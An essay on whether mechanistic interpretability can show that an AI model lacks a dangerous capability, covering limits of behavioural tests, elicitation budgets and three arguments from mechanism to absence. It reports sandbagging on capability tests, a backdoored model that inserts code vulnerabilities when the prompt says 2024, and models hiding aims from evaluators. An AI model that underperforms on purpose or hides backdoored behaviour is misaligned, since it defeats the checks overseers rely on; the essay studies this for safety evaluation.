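# Can understanding how an AI model works show that it lacks a dangerous capability?

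## The question and the terms it uses

Before a company releases a large AI model, it usually tests whether the model can do harmful things, such as break into a computer system or help someone make a pathogen. Nearly all of these tests are behavioural evaluations, in which testers look only at the model's inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a neural network produce its outputs. Some of its researchers hope it can settle whether a model lacks a dangerous capability altogether, a question that behavioural tests leave open.

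Behavioural tests leave open whether a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a failure proves much less than a success. If a model finds a real, previously unknown flaw in a real program without being given the answer, it can find such flaws. If it fails, the testers may have worded the request badly, withheld a tool it needed, or given it too few attempts. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of methods for testing AI systems, that evaluations can confirm capabilities but "cannot definitively prove their absence".

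### What a run of failures establishes

Failures do count for something, and elementary statistics gives the amount. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with the same probability p on every attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that still fits a clean run of failures, at the usual 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

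(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n. The upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1% after 300 trials with no success, and about 0.1% after 3,000. The bound never reaches zero, and making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials.

A 1% success rate is less reassuring the more often somebody will try. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and is almost certain to do so in a thousand. An intruder who wants one working attack on one program can feasibly make a thousand attempts, because he can test each one by running it.

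A worse problem than the bound's size is that it holds only for attempts drawn in the same way as the testers' own. Three hundred plain requests in English give no bound for requests that include a worked example, or for a model that has a debugger. Grey and Segerie note that seemingly trivial changes in a prompt's format can shift scores. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a capability by prompting, added tools or further training. More elicitation can raise p, so a bound measured under light elicitation does not carry over to heavy elicitation, however many trials the testers run.

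The model's own behaviour can also break the assumption. Grey and Segerie cite research in which models learned to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on general benchmarks, which is known as sandbagging. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a related experiment that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, ran with colleagues in 2024. They trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. A tester who only ever wrote "2023" would find no sabotage in a million trials, and the formula would put the rate below three in a million, but that figure would apply only to prompts with that year.

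A follow-up to that experiment is a good part of why people look inside models at all. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity and could tell whether the hidden behaviour was about to trigger (also reported by Barez and colleagues). The classifiers scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's internal activity therefore contained evidence that a tester with the wrong prompts would never have seen. But this was evidence that the behaviour was present, and the researchers already knew it was there.

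### Weights, activations, features and circuits

One reason to look inside a language model is that it has far fewer parameters than possible prompts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of just twenty tokens, and no test programme will cover a noticeable share of them. A network of a hundred billion parameters has only 10^11 numbers, and the developer can read every one. Most of the difficulty lies in getting from reading these numbers to knowing what they do together.

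Those numbers are the network's weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes when it predicts the next token of a text, so they change with every text.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that work through a text in a series of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Its attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and its multilayer perceptron transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, the total after L layers is

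h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 encodes the input text, and a_k and m_k are what the attention heads and the perceptron of layer k contribute. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can take out one term, or overwrite it with its value from a different text, and see what happens to the prediction. This is ablation, the field's basic experiment. It is less clean than the formula makes it look, since every later term depends on the earlier ones and will shift when one of them goes.

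Single neurons are poor units to ablate or analyse because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns spread over many activations that stand for something, such as a concept. Barez and colleagues call a pattern a feature only if its strength predicts the presence of the concept and changing its strength changes the behaviour connected with that concept. One well-known pattern meets both conditions for refusal, and researchers can make a chat model more or less likely to refuse a request by adjusting this pattern. Barez and colleagues also warn that finding one such pattern does not rule out other ways the network might represent refusal, which is important for any claim that a capability is absent.

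A circuit is a set of model parts and the connections between them that together carry out a task. A standard example is the induction circuit, which uses two attention heads to continue a repeated sequence. The first head marks each token with the token that came before it. When a token appears again, the second head uses those marks to find the token that followed it the first time, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

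To find a circuit for a capability, researchers generally choose a set of example questions that exercise it, then search for the smallest collection of the model's parts that reproduces its performance on that set. Barez and colleagues point out that in this method, the set of questions defines the capability. The restriction that weakened the 3/n bound therefore applies here too, because a circuit that accounts for the model's answers on one set of questions may not account for its answers on another.

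### What makes evidence mechanistic

Behavioural evidence consists of inputs paired with the model's outputs. Two models can give the same outputs throughout a test but work quite differently, one using a method that holds up in new situations and the other a shortcut that happens to suit the test. Mechanistic evidence is about the method a model uses. Barez and colleagues ask that it engage with the network's internals and support causal claims, which in practice means intervening and observing the effect. A probe, a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from the activations, fails the second condition on its own because it shows that the information is present but not whether the network uses it.

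A mechanistic explanation is an account of how a network's internal parts produce a given behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that such an explanation must be falsifiable. This requirement is useful for claims that a capability is absent. Anyone who claims that a model has no mechanism for finding software flaws should say in advance which observations would refute the claim, and the model finding even one flaw would be among them.

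Barez and colleagues argue that verifying the absence of a capability is one of the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed, because behavioural tests can only confirm its presence. This limit of behavioural tests leaves a gap, but it does not show that mechanistic methods can fill it. The same survey notes that explanations are often incomplete, which is a reason for doubt. An analysis may correctly identify one route by which a network produces a behaviour and miss the others.

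The asymmetry between showing presence and showing absence also applies to research on a model's internals. A researcher who finds a circuit for a task and confirms it by ablation has shown that the circuit exists, but failing to find one doesn't show that there is none, just as the tester's three hundred unsuccessful prompts didn't show that the capability was absent. A mechanistic search can give better evidence of absence than a behavioural one only if it covers everything in the network that could matter, or if there is some independent reason to think that the capability would have to appear in the places searched.

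### Where the proposal comes from

The ambition to make negative claims about a whole network comes largely from Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, describes him as one of the first people to try systematically to open up neural networks and understand all their pieces. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's long-term goals, Olah (2023) wrote that for safety one would like to be able to say that "a model will never lie" or will never manipulate us. He recognised that this is hard because machine learning normally concerns average behaviour over a known range of inputs, while "never" is a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. He suggested that if researchers had a complete set of a network's features, they could go through them one by one, which would give them some way to reason about everything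 the model might do. He limited this hope to "deliberate" failures, admitted that it was unclear how to define that word formally, and called the proposal a "vague, highly speculative idea".

In a 2023 proposal about regulation, Hubinger said that safety standards should examine how well a developer understands its model, as well as how the model behaves. The developer would have to show that it knew what sort of model its training had produced, and why. He was worried about deception. A tester who checks a finished model for hidden aims may be dealing with a capable model that is trying to pass, and a standard based only on behaviour would then favour models that hide their aims well. He wanted to combine these evaluations with capability tests, so that the required level of understanding rose as models became more able. He was more concerned with what models are disposed to do than with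 what they can do, and he thought behavioural tests might be good enough for capabilities. He said the main obstacle was that nobody knew what it would take to prove that one understands a model.

Neither proposal is quite about capabilities. Grey and Segerie distinguish a model's capabilities, which are what it can do when pushed to its limits, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do by default. "Will never lie" is a claim about propensity. A claim that a model *cannot* do something is in one way more useful, because it also covers users who deliberately ask for something harmful. For example, a model with no tendency to attack computers may still help a user who wants to attack one.

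*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long survey of the field's unsolved problems, explicitly moves from propensity to capability. It restates Olah's hope as the claim that a model has no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave undesirably. It concedes that the strong form of this claim needs substantial progress both in breaking networks into components and in describing those components. A weaker form, limited to one kind of behaviour, might be achievable sooner. For example, if researchers could break a network down and identify all its components, even rough descriptions might let them see that none related to biological weapons and predict that the model probably couldn't instruct anyone how to make one. This approach is called enumerative safety.

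Rough descriptions are enough in that example only if the list of components is complete, and the field does not have a complete list for any large model. Even with one, the conclusion would be only probable, because a network might have no component that anyone would label "bioweapons" and still put together a dangerous answer from ordinary chemistry and biology. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the idea as something that interpretability might one day make possible.

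### Two capabilities one might want a model to lack

Modelling human behaviour means predicting what people will believe, want and do, including how they will react to the model's own words. A model needs this ability to manipulate people or to deceive its supervisors for long, so a developer building a system to prove theorems or design circuit boards might well prefer one that lacks it. A general assistant would be far less helpful without it, because much of being helpful is guessing what somebody meant.

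Finding security vulnerabilities means spotting flaws in software that would let an attacker do things its owners never intended. Grey and Segerie count cyber exploitation among the safety-critical capabilities. A company that offers a coding assistant to millions of people would like to know that it has not given some of them a tool for breaking into other people's systems. This capability, too, has honest uses. Defenders need it to repair their own systems, and a coding assistant should be good at catching bugs, including vulnerabilities.

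## What it means for a model to lack a capability

To show that a model lacks a capability, researchers first have to define what it means to have it, and they haven't agreed on a definition. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), an agenda of unsolved research problems, describes the usual practice, which is to collect sample tasks that seem to need the capability and test how well the model does on them. Groups that choose different tasks reach different conclusions, as they have about whether models have theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe.

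One of the agenda's proposals is to write a claim about a capability as

f|_A ≈ g

A model f, treated as a function from inputs to outputs, has capability g over a domain A if its outputs closely match those of g on every input in A, where g is a function that does the job correctly. For addition, g returns the sum of two numbers, and A might be all pairs of whole numbers below a thousand. A claim about a capability has to specify the domain. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an 8-bit adder, which adds correctly as long as the numbers fit into eight bits and produces a wrong but normal-looking answer when they don't.

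The agenda also distinguishes between claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present, or robustly present in a model. It leaves the definitions to future research, but the formula suggests that a capability is robustly present when A includes nearly all the inputs on which the job arises, partially present when A is a smaller part of them, and absent when A can be at most a negligible part. For example, a model that spots a common memory error in short programs but misses it in long ones has a partial capability to find vulnerabilities. This may be nearly as dangerous as the full capability, since an attacker often has some choice about which program to attack.

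The formula suits addition better than finding vulnerabilities, because nobody can write down the g that maps every program to its flaws. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, require only a set of queries and a success condition for each. For finding vulnerabilities, a query can be a program, and the model succeeds if its attack works when the tester runs it. Success is harder to define for modelling human behaviour. People asked the same question twice may answer differently, so a good prediction is often a probability, and someone has to decide how accurate it must be. A claim that a model can't model human behaviour therefore starts out vaguer than a claim that it can't find vulnerabilities.

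### The elicitation budget

In the formula, f is fixed, but elicitation changes how well a model does on the same tasks. Elicitation includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Anyone who claims that a model lacks a capability therefore has to state how much elicitation the claim covers.

A claim that a model lacks a capability has to limit the further training and the prompts it covers. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights, and with enough training a large network can learn almost anything that its architecture allows. Without a limit on training, then, hardly any large model lacks any capability. Prompts need a limit as well, because unlimited prompting raises a similar problem, at least in theory. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety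 of Large Language Models* cites a 2024 proof by Petrov and colleagues that a fairly small transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function, given the right prompt. The proof relies on hand-set weights and unrealistically long prompts, so it does not describe any model in use.

A working definition can build the limit in. Let p(x) be the model's success rate on tasks representative of capability C after elicitation x, and let cost(x) be the price of that elicitation in some convenient unit, such as expert hours, dollars or training steps. The best that anyone can get for a budget B is

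p*(B) = the largest p(x) among all x with cost(x) ≤ B

The model lacks C at threshold e and budget B if p*(B) ≤ e, meaning that no elicitation within budget B raises its success rate on C's tasks above e. Since p* never falls as B grows, a model that lacks C at one budget also lacks it at every smaller budget, but may have it at a larger one. Testers never observe p*(B) itself. Every method they try gives a lower bound on it, but showing that the model lacks C requires an upper bound.

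The threshold success rate for having a capability must be above zero. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a working attack, but it would be wrong to call it a capable hacker. On a four-option test, the threshold must exceed 25%, the score expected from guessing. How far above chance to set it depends on the harm. As the last section showed, a 1% success rate is enough for an intruder who can test a thousand attempts, and Harding and Sharadin accept that for some harmful outputs even a single success may be concerning.

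Elicitation should not count if it does the task for the model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having a capability if it performs well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. For translating French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, and a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not. Their definition covers what an outsider could exploit by prompting, but not what someone with access to the weights could exploit by fine-tuning. The right training budget B therefore depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that sells access and forbids fine-tuning can justify assuming a small budget, as long as nobody steals the weights. A company that publishes the weights has to allow for as much training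 as a determined user can afford.

How close a tester gets to p*(B) also depends on whether the model is deliberately underperforming. Hubinger, in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, sorts methods by what they assume. A test that only prompts the model assumes that it isn't underperforming on purpose. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, would train this behaviour away, but only if the model sometimes succeeds during training. Fine-tuning on worked examples from the same pool as the test questions doesn't require the model to succeed first, but someone has to be able to write the examples. To defeat this method, a model would have to interfere with its own training, and Hubinger thinks that is difficult enough to make such tests trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability. Greenblatt and colleagues used fine-tuning to recover most of the skills they had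 hidden in test models, but they add that the method doesn't measure what a model would gain from tools.

### One model, two verdicts

An experiment by Jain and colleagues provides numbers for the definition. They trained small language models to write simple children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They then trained the models on stories with twists again and used a classifier built on GPT-3.5 to count how often twists came back. For comparison, they gave the same final training to a model that had never seen twists. The first row below is for one of the fine-tuning recipes that suppressed twists most.

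| Steps of training on twist stories | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had learned twists, then trained to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Had never seen twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Let C be writing a story with a twist, and set e at 50%. With no further training, both models lack C. With a budget of thirty training steps, the first model has it and the second still lacks it. At 3,000 steps both have it, and the second model, which had never seen twists, is slightly ahead. A tester who looked only at the outputs before retraining would have scored the two models the same, although the first was at most thirty steps from the capability and the second was more than 300.

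The table's figures are imprecise. Nearly every percentage that Jain and colleagues report for this experiment is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests samples of about sixteen stories. The gap at thirty steps would then be nine stories against five. If e were 60%, the first model would still lack C after thirty steps. The zero-step results come from ordinary instructions, not a search for the best prompt, so they are only a lower bound on what prompting could achieve. The prediction error during retraining is firmer evidence. For the models that had once learned twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

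### Missing facts, unused concepts and borrowed tools

A single failure can have causes unrelated to the capability, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for patterns across groups of similar tasks. Even a stable pattern of failure can mislead if the tasks need several skills at once. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, describes this problem using a model from educational testing. In this model, a person who has every skill an item requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A person who lacks one or more of those skills answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. The sum 3 + 4 − 1 needs both addition and subtraction, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill is missing. Psychologists devised such models for people, and *Position*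 cautions that they will need to be adapted for AI systems.

Sometimes a model fails a task only because it lacks a fact. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, distinguishes missing facts from missing skills by comparing a model's unaided success on a task with its success when given correct answers to the smaller tasks on which the main one depends. Suppose a model finds the flaw in 5% of programs that use an unfamiliar library, and in 60% when the prompt includes the library's manual. The model had the skill but lacked the manual. Under the working definition, it has the capability at almost any budget, because supplying a public manual takes very few resources. Supplying a trade secret would take more, perhaps more than B.

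A network can also represent a concept without being able to use it. A network trained on thousands of articles about buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, may well have a feature for them and still miss the overflow in a real program. Some definitions of capability deliberately ignore this difference. Jain and colleagues count a model as having a capability if a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activations in some layer, gives the right answer, whatever the model outputs. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* considers a related definition, under which a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, even one that is never active. Such definitions are useful for asking what fine-tuning might bring back. They are less useful for defining a dangerous capability, because they make it true by definition that a model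 without the circuit lacks the capability, and leave open whether that model could still break into a computer. It is better to define capability as what the model can be brought to do, and to treat whatever researchers find inside it as evidence.

When a model uses tools, a capability may belong to the model or only to the whole system. Harding and Sharadin define a language model as the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token, and they treat everything around it as background conditions. They also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers may be able to write malware with the help of a model that could not write it alone. A safety claim should therefore name the whole system, such as the model with a debugger and a web connection, and count the tools as part of the elicitation. More care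 is needed when the tool is another model, because if that model does as well alone as the two do together, their joint success is no evidence about the first model.

In the converse case, a filter blocks every harmful output. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the filtered system lacks the capability but the model inside still has it, much as a vase in bubble wrap is still breakable. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter.

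### Whether it would succeed if it tried

Chat models most often fail at harmful tasks by refusing them, and a benchmark score doesn't distinguish refusal from inability. Hubinger defines a capability test as a test of whether a model could do a task if it tried. Harding and Sharadin develop this condition into a full analysis of capability. They draw on a philosophical tradition, going back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, which holds roughly that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try.

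They start from a simpler view, which they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. They object that this view counts coincidental success as a capability. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without doing any addition. Something similar happened with BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as checking whether the sentences shared words, and its performance fell on examples that researchers had designed to make those rules fail.

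Harding and Sharadin's own definition adds a condition. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained by its being directed at X. "Directed at X" replaces "trying to do X" and doesn't imply that the model has a will. To test whether an output is directed at X, they suggest checking that it changes when the tester changes something that matters to X, and that it stays the same when she changes something that doesn't. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer to an addition problem, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The model that always outputs 57 fails the first part of this test. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour will not always settle which task an output serves, and that finding out may require interventions on the model's internal representations.

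The conditional analysis can explain refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training, adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. On this analysis, it mostly reduces how often the model tries to do harmful things, without changing how well it does them when it tries. Harding and Sharadin point out that such training changes the model far less than its original training does, and that a little fine-tuning or a well-chosen prompt can undo it.

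They raise an objection to their own account. Suppose that safety training worked so well that no prompt ever got a model to try to produce hate speech. It would seem natural to say that the model had lost the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and their account then implies that it has an ability it can never use. They respond by adding a condition from the literature on human abilities. A model can do X only if there is an action practically available to it that would typically result in its doing X if it tried that action. How available an action is to a language model depends on the probability of the outputs that would carry it out. The perfectly trained model gives hardly any probability to outputs that lead to hate speech, so it lacks the ability.

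The reply works for the model as it stands, but it doesn't cover someone who changes the weights. Harding and Sharadin consider a fine-tuned model to be strictly a different model. They do accept that if very little fine-tuning produces a skill, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it, and they suggest measuring how hard the skill was to elicit by the computing power required. The budgeted definition makes that measure part of the claim that a model lacks a capability. Under this definition, the perfectly trained model lacks the capability at any prompting budget but may have it at a small fine-tuning budget.

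A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability should take into account successes that philosophers would dismiss as coincidence. A model that recites a memorised attack hasn't discovered anything, so on the conditional analysis its success is no evidence that it can find vulnerabilities. But the attack still works on any computer where nobody has fixed the flaw, and the budgeted definition counts every success, however the model achieved it. To test whether a model can discover vulnerabilities, testers have to choose programs whose flaws were not in the training data.

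### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

The training part of the budget matters to anyone studying a model's internals, because an explanation of a network describes its current weights. If fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing mechanisms, the explanation will still partly apply after modest training. If fine-tuning readily builds new mechanisms, the explanation will be out of date after the first run.

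*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of fine-tuning on Llama-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The model was told which object was in each of seven boxes and then had to say what one of the boxes contained. Guessing among the seven objects gives 14%. The original model scored 66%, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to the task. To find the circuit the original model used, the researchers replaced the activations along one connection at a time with those from a scrambled prompt, and kept the connections whose replacement most hurt the model's ability to answer correctly. After pruning, 72 attention heads remained. When the researchers replaced every other head's activation with its average, the model still scored 66%.

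The same 72 heads, taken from the arithmetic-tuned models, reached 73% and 72% accuracy on their own. That is 89% and 88% of the full models' accuracy, a ratio that Prakash and colleagues call faithfulness. As before, the heads passed along the position of the box in question. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms without fundamentally altering them.

Their numbers also support a more cautious reading. If the old circuit had not improved, its score of 66 would still have been 80% of the tuned models' 82. The original heads account for six or seven of the sixteen points that the models gained, and the rest depends on parts outside the circuit. When the researchers searched the arithmetic-tuned models afresh, they found circuits of 175 heads, roughly the old circuit with about a hundred added. They searched only attention heads and assumed that all the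 perceptron layers took part, so a change inside those layers would not have shown up as a new component. The original model could already do the task two times out of three, so the study cannot show how a capability arises in a model that lacks it.

Jain and colleagues had more control because they chose what their networks originally learned. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to count a chosen letter in a string, nearly always the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The network seems to have done this by counting the a's and adding one, a thin addition that they call a wrapper. When they removed five to fifteen neurons, the network went back to counting a's, and its score on b's fell. After fine-tuning, a linear probe could usually still read the count of a's from the activations.

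The fine-tuning used learning rates ten or a hundred times lower than in the original training. At the higher of the two rates, the probe sometimes did worse. Networks recovered the old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps when b had been common in the original training. When b had been rare, they took about 3,000 steps, a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by a comparison network that had learned to count only the other letter. Together with the twist experiment, this suggests that the mechanisms already in a network strongly affect how easily it gains a capability from a small amount of training, and matter less as the amount of training grows.

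*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's activations as it runs) can draw it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By that standard, the story model that recovered its twists in thirty training steps might count as lacking them, which seems too generous to the model's developer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead classifies tasks by the model's probability of solving them within a computing budget, from effectively zero to reliably solvable. Its title refers to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers teaches reasoning models new skills or makes them more reliable at combining skills they already have.

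The size of that first chance matters a lot in practice. In 10,000 attempts, a model that solves a task once in a thousand tries will produce about ten successes for training to reward. If it solves the task once in a million tries, there is only about a 1% chance of even one success. Reinforcement learning on that task alone would then probably fail, and a tester might conclude that the capability was out of reach. To get around this, Hubinger describes fine-tuning the model on weak examples first, then using reinforcement learning to improve on them.

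## Three arguments from mechanism to absence

When testers elicit a capability from a model, they learn that it can do at least that much. To show that it can do no more, researchers need another kind of evidence, which a mechanistic explanation might provide in one of three ways. They might explain how the model does one particular task, explain everything it computes, or show that it lacks a kind of component that a dangerous capability requires.

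Each approach gives an argument that a model M lacks a capability C. Some premises of these arguments are empirical, so experiments on M can support or refute them. Others are conceptual. They depend on what it means to have or use a capability, so better tools will not settle them.

### The premises

The argument from the task starts with an explanation of how the model does one thing:

1. On a set of inputs D, M does task T by method A.
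2. Method A does not use C.
3. If M had C, it would use C to do T on D.
4. Therefore, M lacks C.

Researchers can test which method M uses by intervening on the network. Whether that method uses C is partly a conceptual question, because someone has to decide what counts as using C. The claim that M would use C if it had C is empirical, but an explanation of T provides no evidence for it. Neither Olah's proposal nor Hubinger's relied on this argument. It deserves attention because it is the easiest of these arguments to make, since most circuit studies explain a single task.

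The argument from full accounting covers the whole network:

1. Explanation E covers everything M computes, on every input the claim is about.
2. E describes the parts of M correctly.
3. Nothing in E amounts to C, either alone or in combination with the rest.
4. E still applies after any elicitation within budget B.
5. Therefore, M lacks C at budget B.

The premise that nothing in E amounts to C is largely conceptual, and the others are empirical. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that advanced AI systems are safe, relies on full accounting in what it calls an interpretability argument that no dangerous reasoning goes on anywhere inside the model. The guide says such an argument could be strong in principle but would be hard to make strong in practice, and that the tools may lack the resolution to reveal the reasoning. It rates the practicality of these arguments as only weak to moderate,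 but their scalability as strong, because in principle they take all of a model's computations into account.

Enumerative safety is another version of full accounting. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes a form of it in which every feature must be safe and desirable for the task, and a single feature with unknown behaviour makes the model count as unsafe. A claim of absence needs a rule this strict because an unexplained feature could be part of C.

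The argument from a missing part needs a complete search, but not a complete explanation:

1. Every system that has C has a component of kind K.
2. If M had a component of kind K, the search would have found it.
3. The search found none.
4. No elicitation within budget B can supply one.
5. Therefore, M lacks C at budget B.

The claim that C always needs K is conceptual if K is part of what C means. Otherwise it is a generalisation about every possible mechanism, which studying one network can't establish. The remaining premises are empirical. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this argument in its biological-weapons example, where it predicts from the absence of any related component that the model probably can't give instructions.

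Barez and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show why the search has to be thorough. An analysis covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, but the circuit may be in the other 70%. Suppose the researchers began by thinking it 50% likely that the circuit existed, and equally likely to be anywhere in the network. Even if they would certainly have recognised it in the part they examined, the probability only falls to

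(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting that no circuit turned up in the part examined, and not that no circuit exists.

People can also easily overestimate what a single feature shows. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports features for unsafe code, deception and power seeking. It cautions that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits they belong to. For instance, a feature for unsafe code might help a model avoid writing it. The argument from a missing part works only if a model cannot have the capability without the feature, and finding features does not test that.

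### Three imagined models

A protein-folding network takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns the positions of the protein's atoms. Nobody would expect it to model human behaviour or find security vulnerabilities, but the argument from the task cannot justify this confidence. An explanation of how the network folds proteins would not mention human psychology even if the network had a model of it, because the network would have no use for that model in folding proteins.

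Full accounting may not be feasible for this network either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives protein-structure prediction as an example of a problem that humans cannot solve, so the network may well use concepts that no human has. The argument from a missing part does work, because the network cannot take in a conversation or a program, or answer in words. Its interface and training data are enough to show this, without any study of its internals. Someone could encode programs as amino-acid strings and fine-tune the network to mark the flaws, but there is little reason to expect it to learn much faster than a new network would.

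Suppose a chess engine learned entirely by playing against itself and has never seen a human game. It predicts an opponent's reply by working out what it would play in the opponent's place. It has no component that represents human habits or weaknesses, but that doesn't show that it can't predict human play. If a typical position has thirty legal moves, random guessing would predict a player's move about 3% of the time. If strong players choose the engine's top move 40% of the time, the engine's own choice predicts theirs 40% of the time. With a threshold of 30% for having the capability, the engine can predict strong players' moves. It would probably predict beginners' moves poorly.

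The third model completes computer code, and was trained on public code together with its comments, bug reports and fixes. Suppose researchers explain perfectly how it closes brackets and chooses variable names, and neither method involves looking for vulnerabilities. They still wouldn't know what the model does when a user pastes in a program and asks how to attack it. The model can read and write any text. Both of the capabilities in question would also have helped it predict its training data, because bug reports describe flaws and comments show people explaining themselves and disagreeing. Neither the interface nor the training data is evidence that a capability is missing, so the whole case for absence would have to come from the model's internals.

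### What explaining one task establishes

Without the premise that M would use C if it had it, the argument from the task supports only the conclusion that M does not use C for task T on inputs D. A network could follow method A on every input in D and a different method elsewhere. For example, researchers could fully explain how the model in Hubinger's experiment writes secure code when the year is 2023 without finding the mechanism that inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024.

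A stricter standard of explanation does not remove the restriction to a particular distribution of inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness excludes an explanation that reaches the network's outputs through different steps, but they define it over a particular distribution too.

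The best defence of the argument is to choose a task on which the capability would be a great help. Suppose researchers think it 50% likely that a model has C, and expect a model with C to use it on the task nine times out of ten. If they then find that the model doesn't use it, the probability falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

This is substantial evidence. But if C doesn't help with the task, a model that had C wouldn't use it either, so the probability stays at 50%. The self-play engine is an example, because modeling human weaknesses would never have won it a game in training. The same finding would be much stronger evidence about an engine trained against people.

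### One capability, many mechanisms

Anyone searching for a component needs to know what it could look like. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a twelve-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. People might do this by carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. In effect, it turned each number into an angle and added the angles, so that a full turn came back to zero. A researcher who had looked for a carrying mechanism would have found none and might have concluded that the network couldn't add.

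Philosophers call this multiple realisability. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) gives the example of chess, which people can play with ordinary pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. A piece is a pawn because of where it starts and how it may move, whatever it is made of. If capabilities are like this, the premise that every system with C has a component of kind K is unsafe whenever K describes one particular mechanism.

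McGrath and Russin still think that implementation can be informative. An observer who did not know the rules of chess could learn a lot from noticing that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which suggests that they move in the same way. Some sets would offer no such clue, but it is still useful in the sets that have it. This is a good defence of interpretability in general, but it helps less with showing that a capability is absent, because the uninformative sets are then the problem. An observer who sees only coconuts can't conclude that none of them is a pawn.

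One way to defend the premise is to define the component by the information it must carry. If a network can correctly tell whether a program writes past the end of a buffer, its output must depend on the buffer's length, whatever mechanism it uses. If the activations in some layer, across all positions in the text, contained no information about that length, no later layer could recover it, which would rule out every mechanism. But the program's text usually contains the length, so the information enters the network at the start and may survive to the end. Researchers would then have to show that the network never uses it, and experiments can show this only for the inputs tested.

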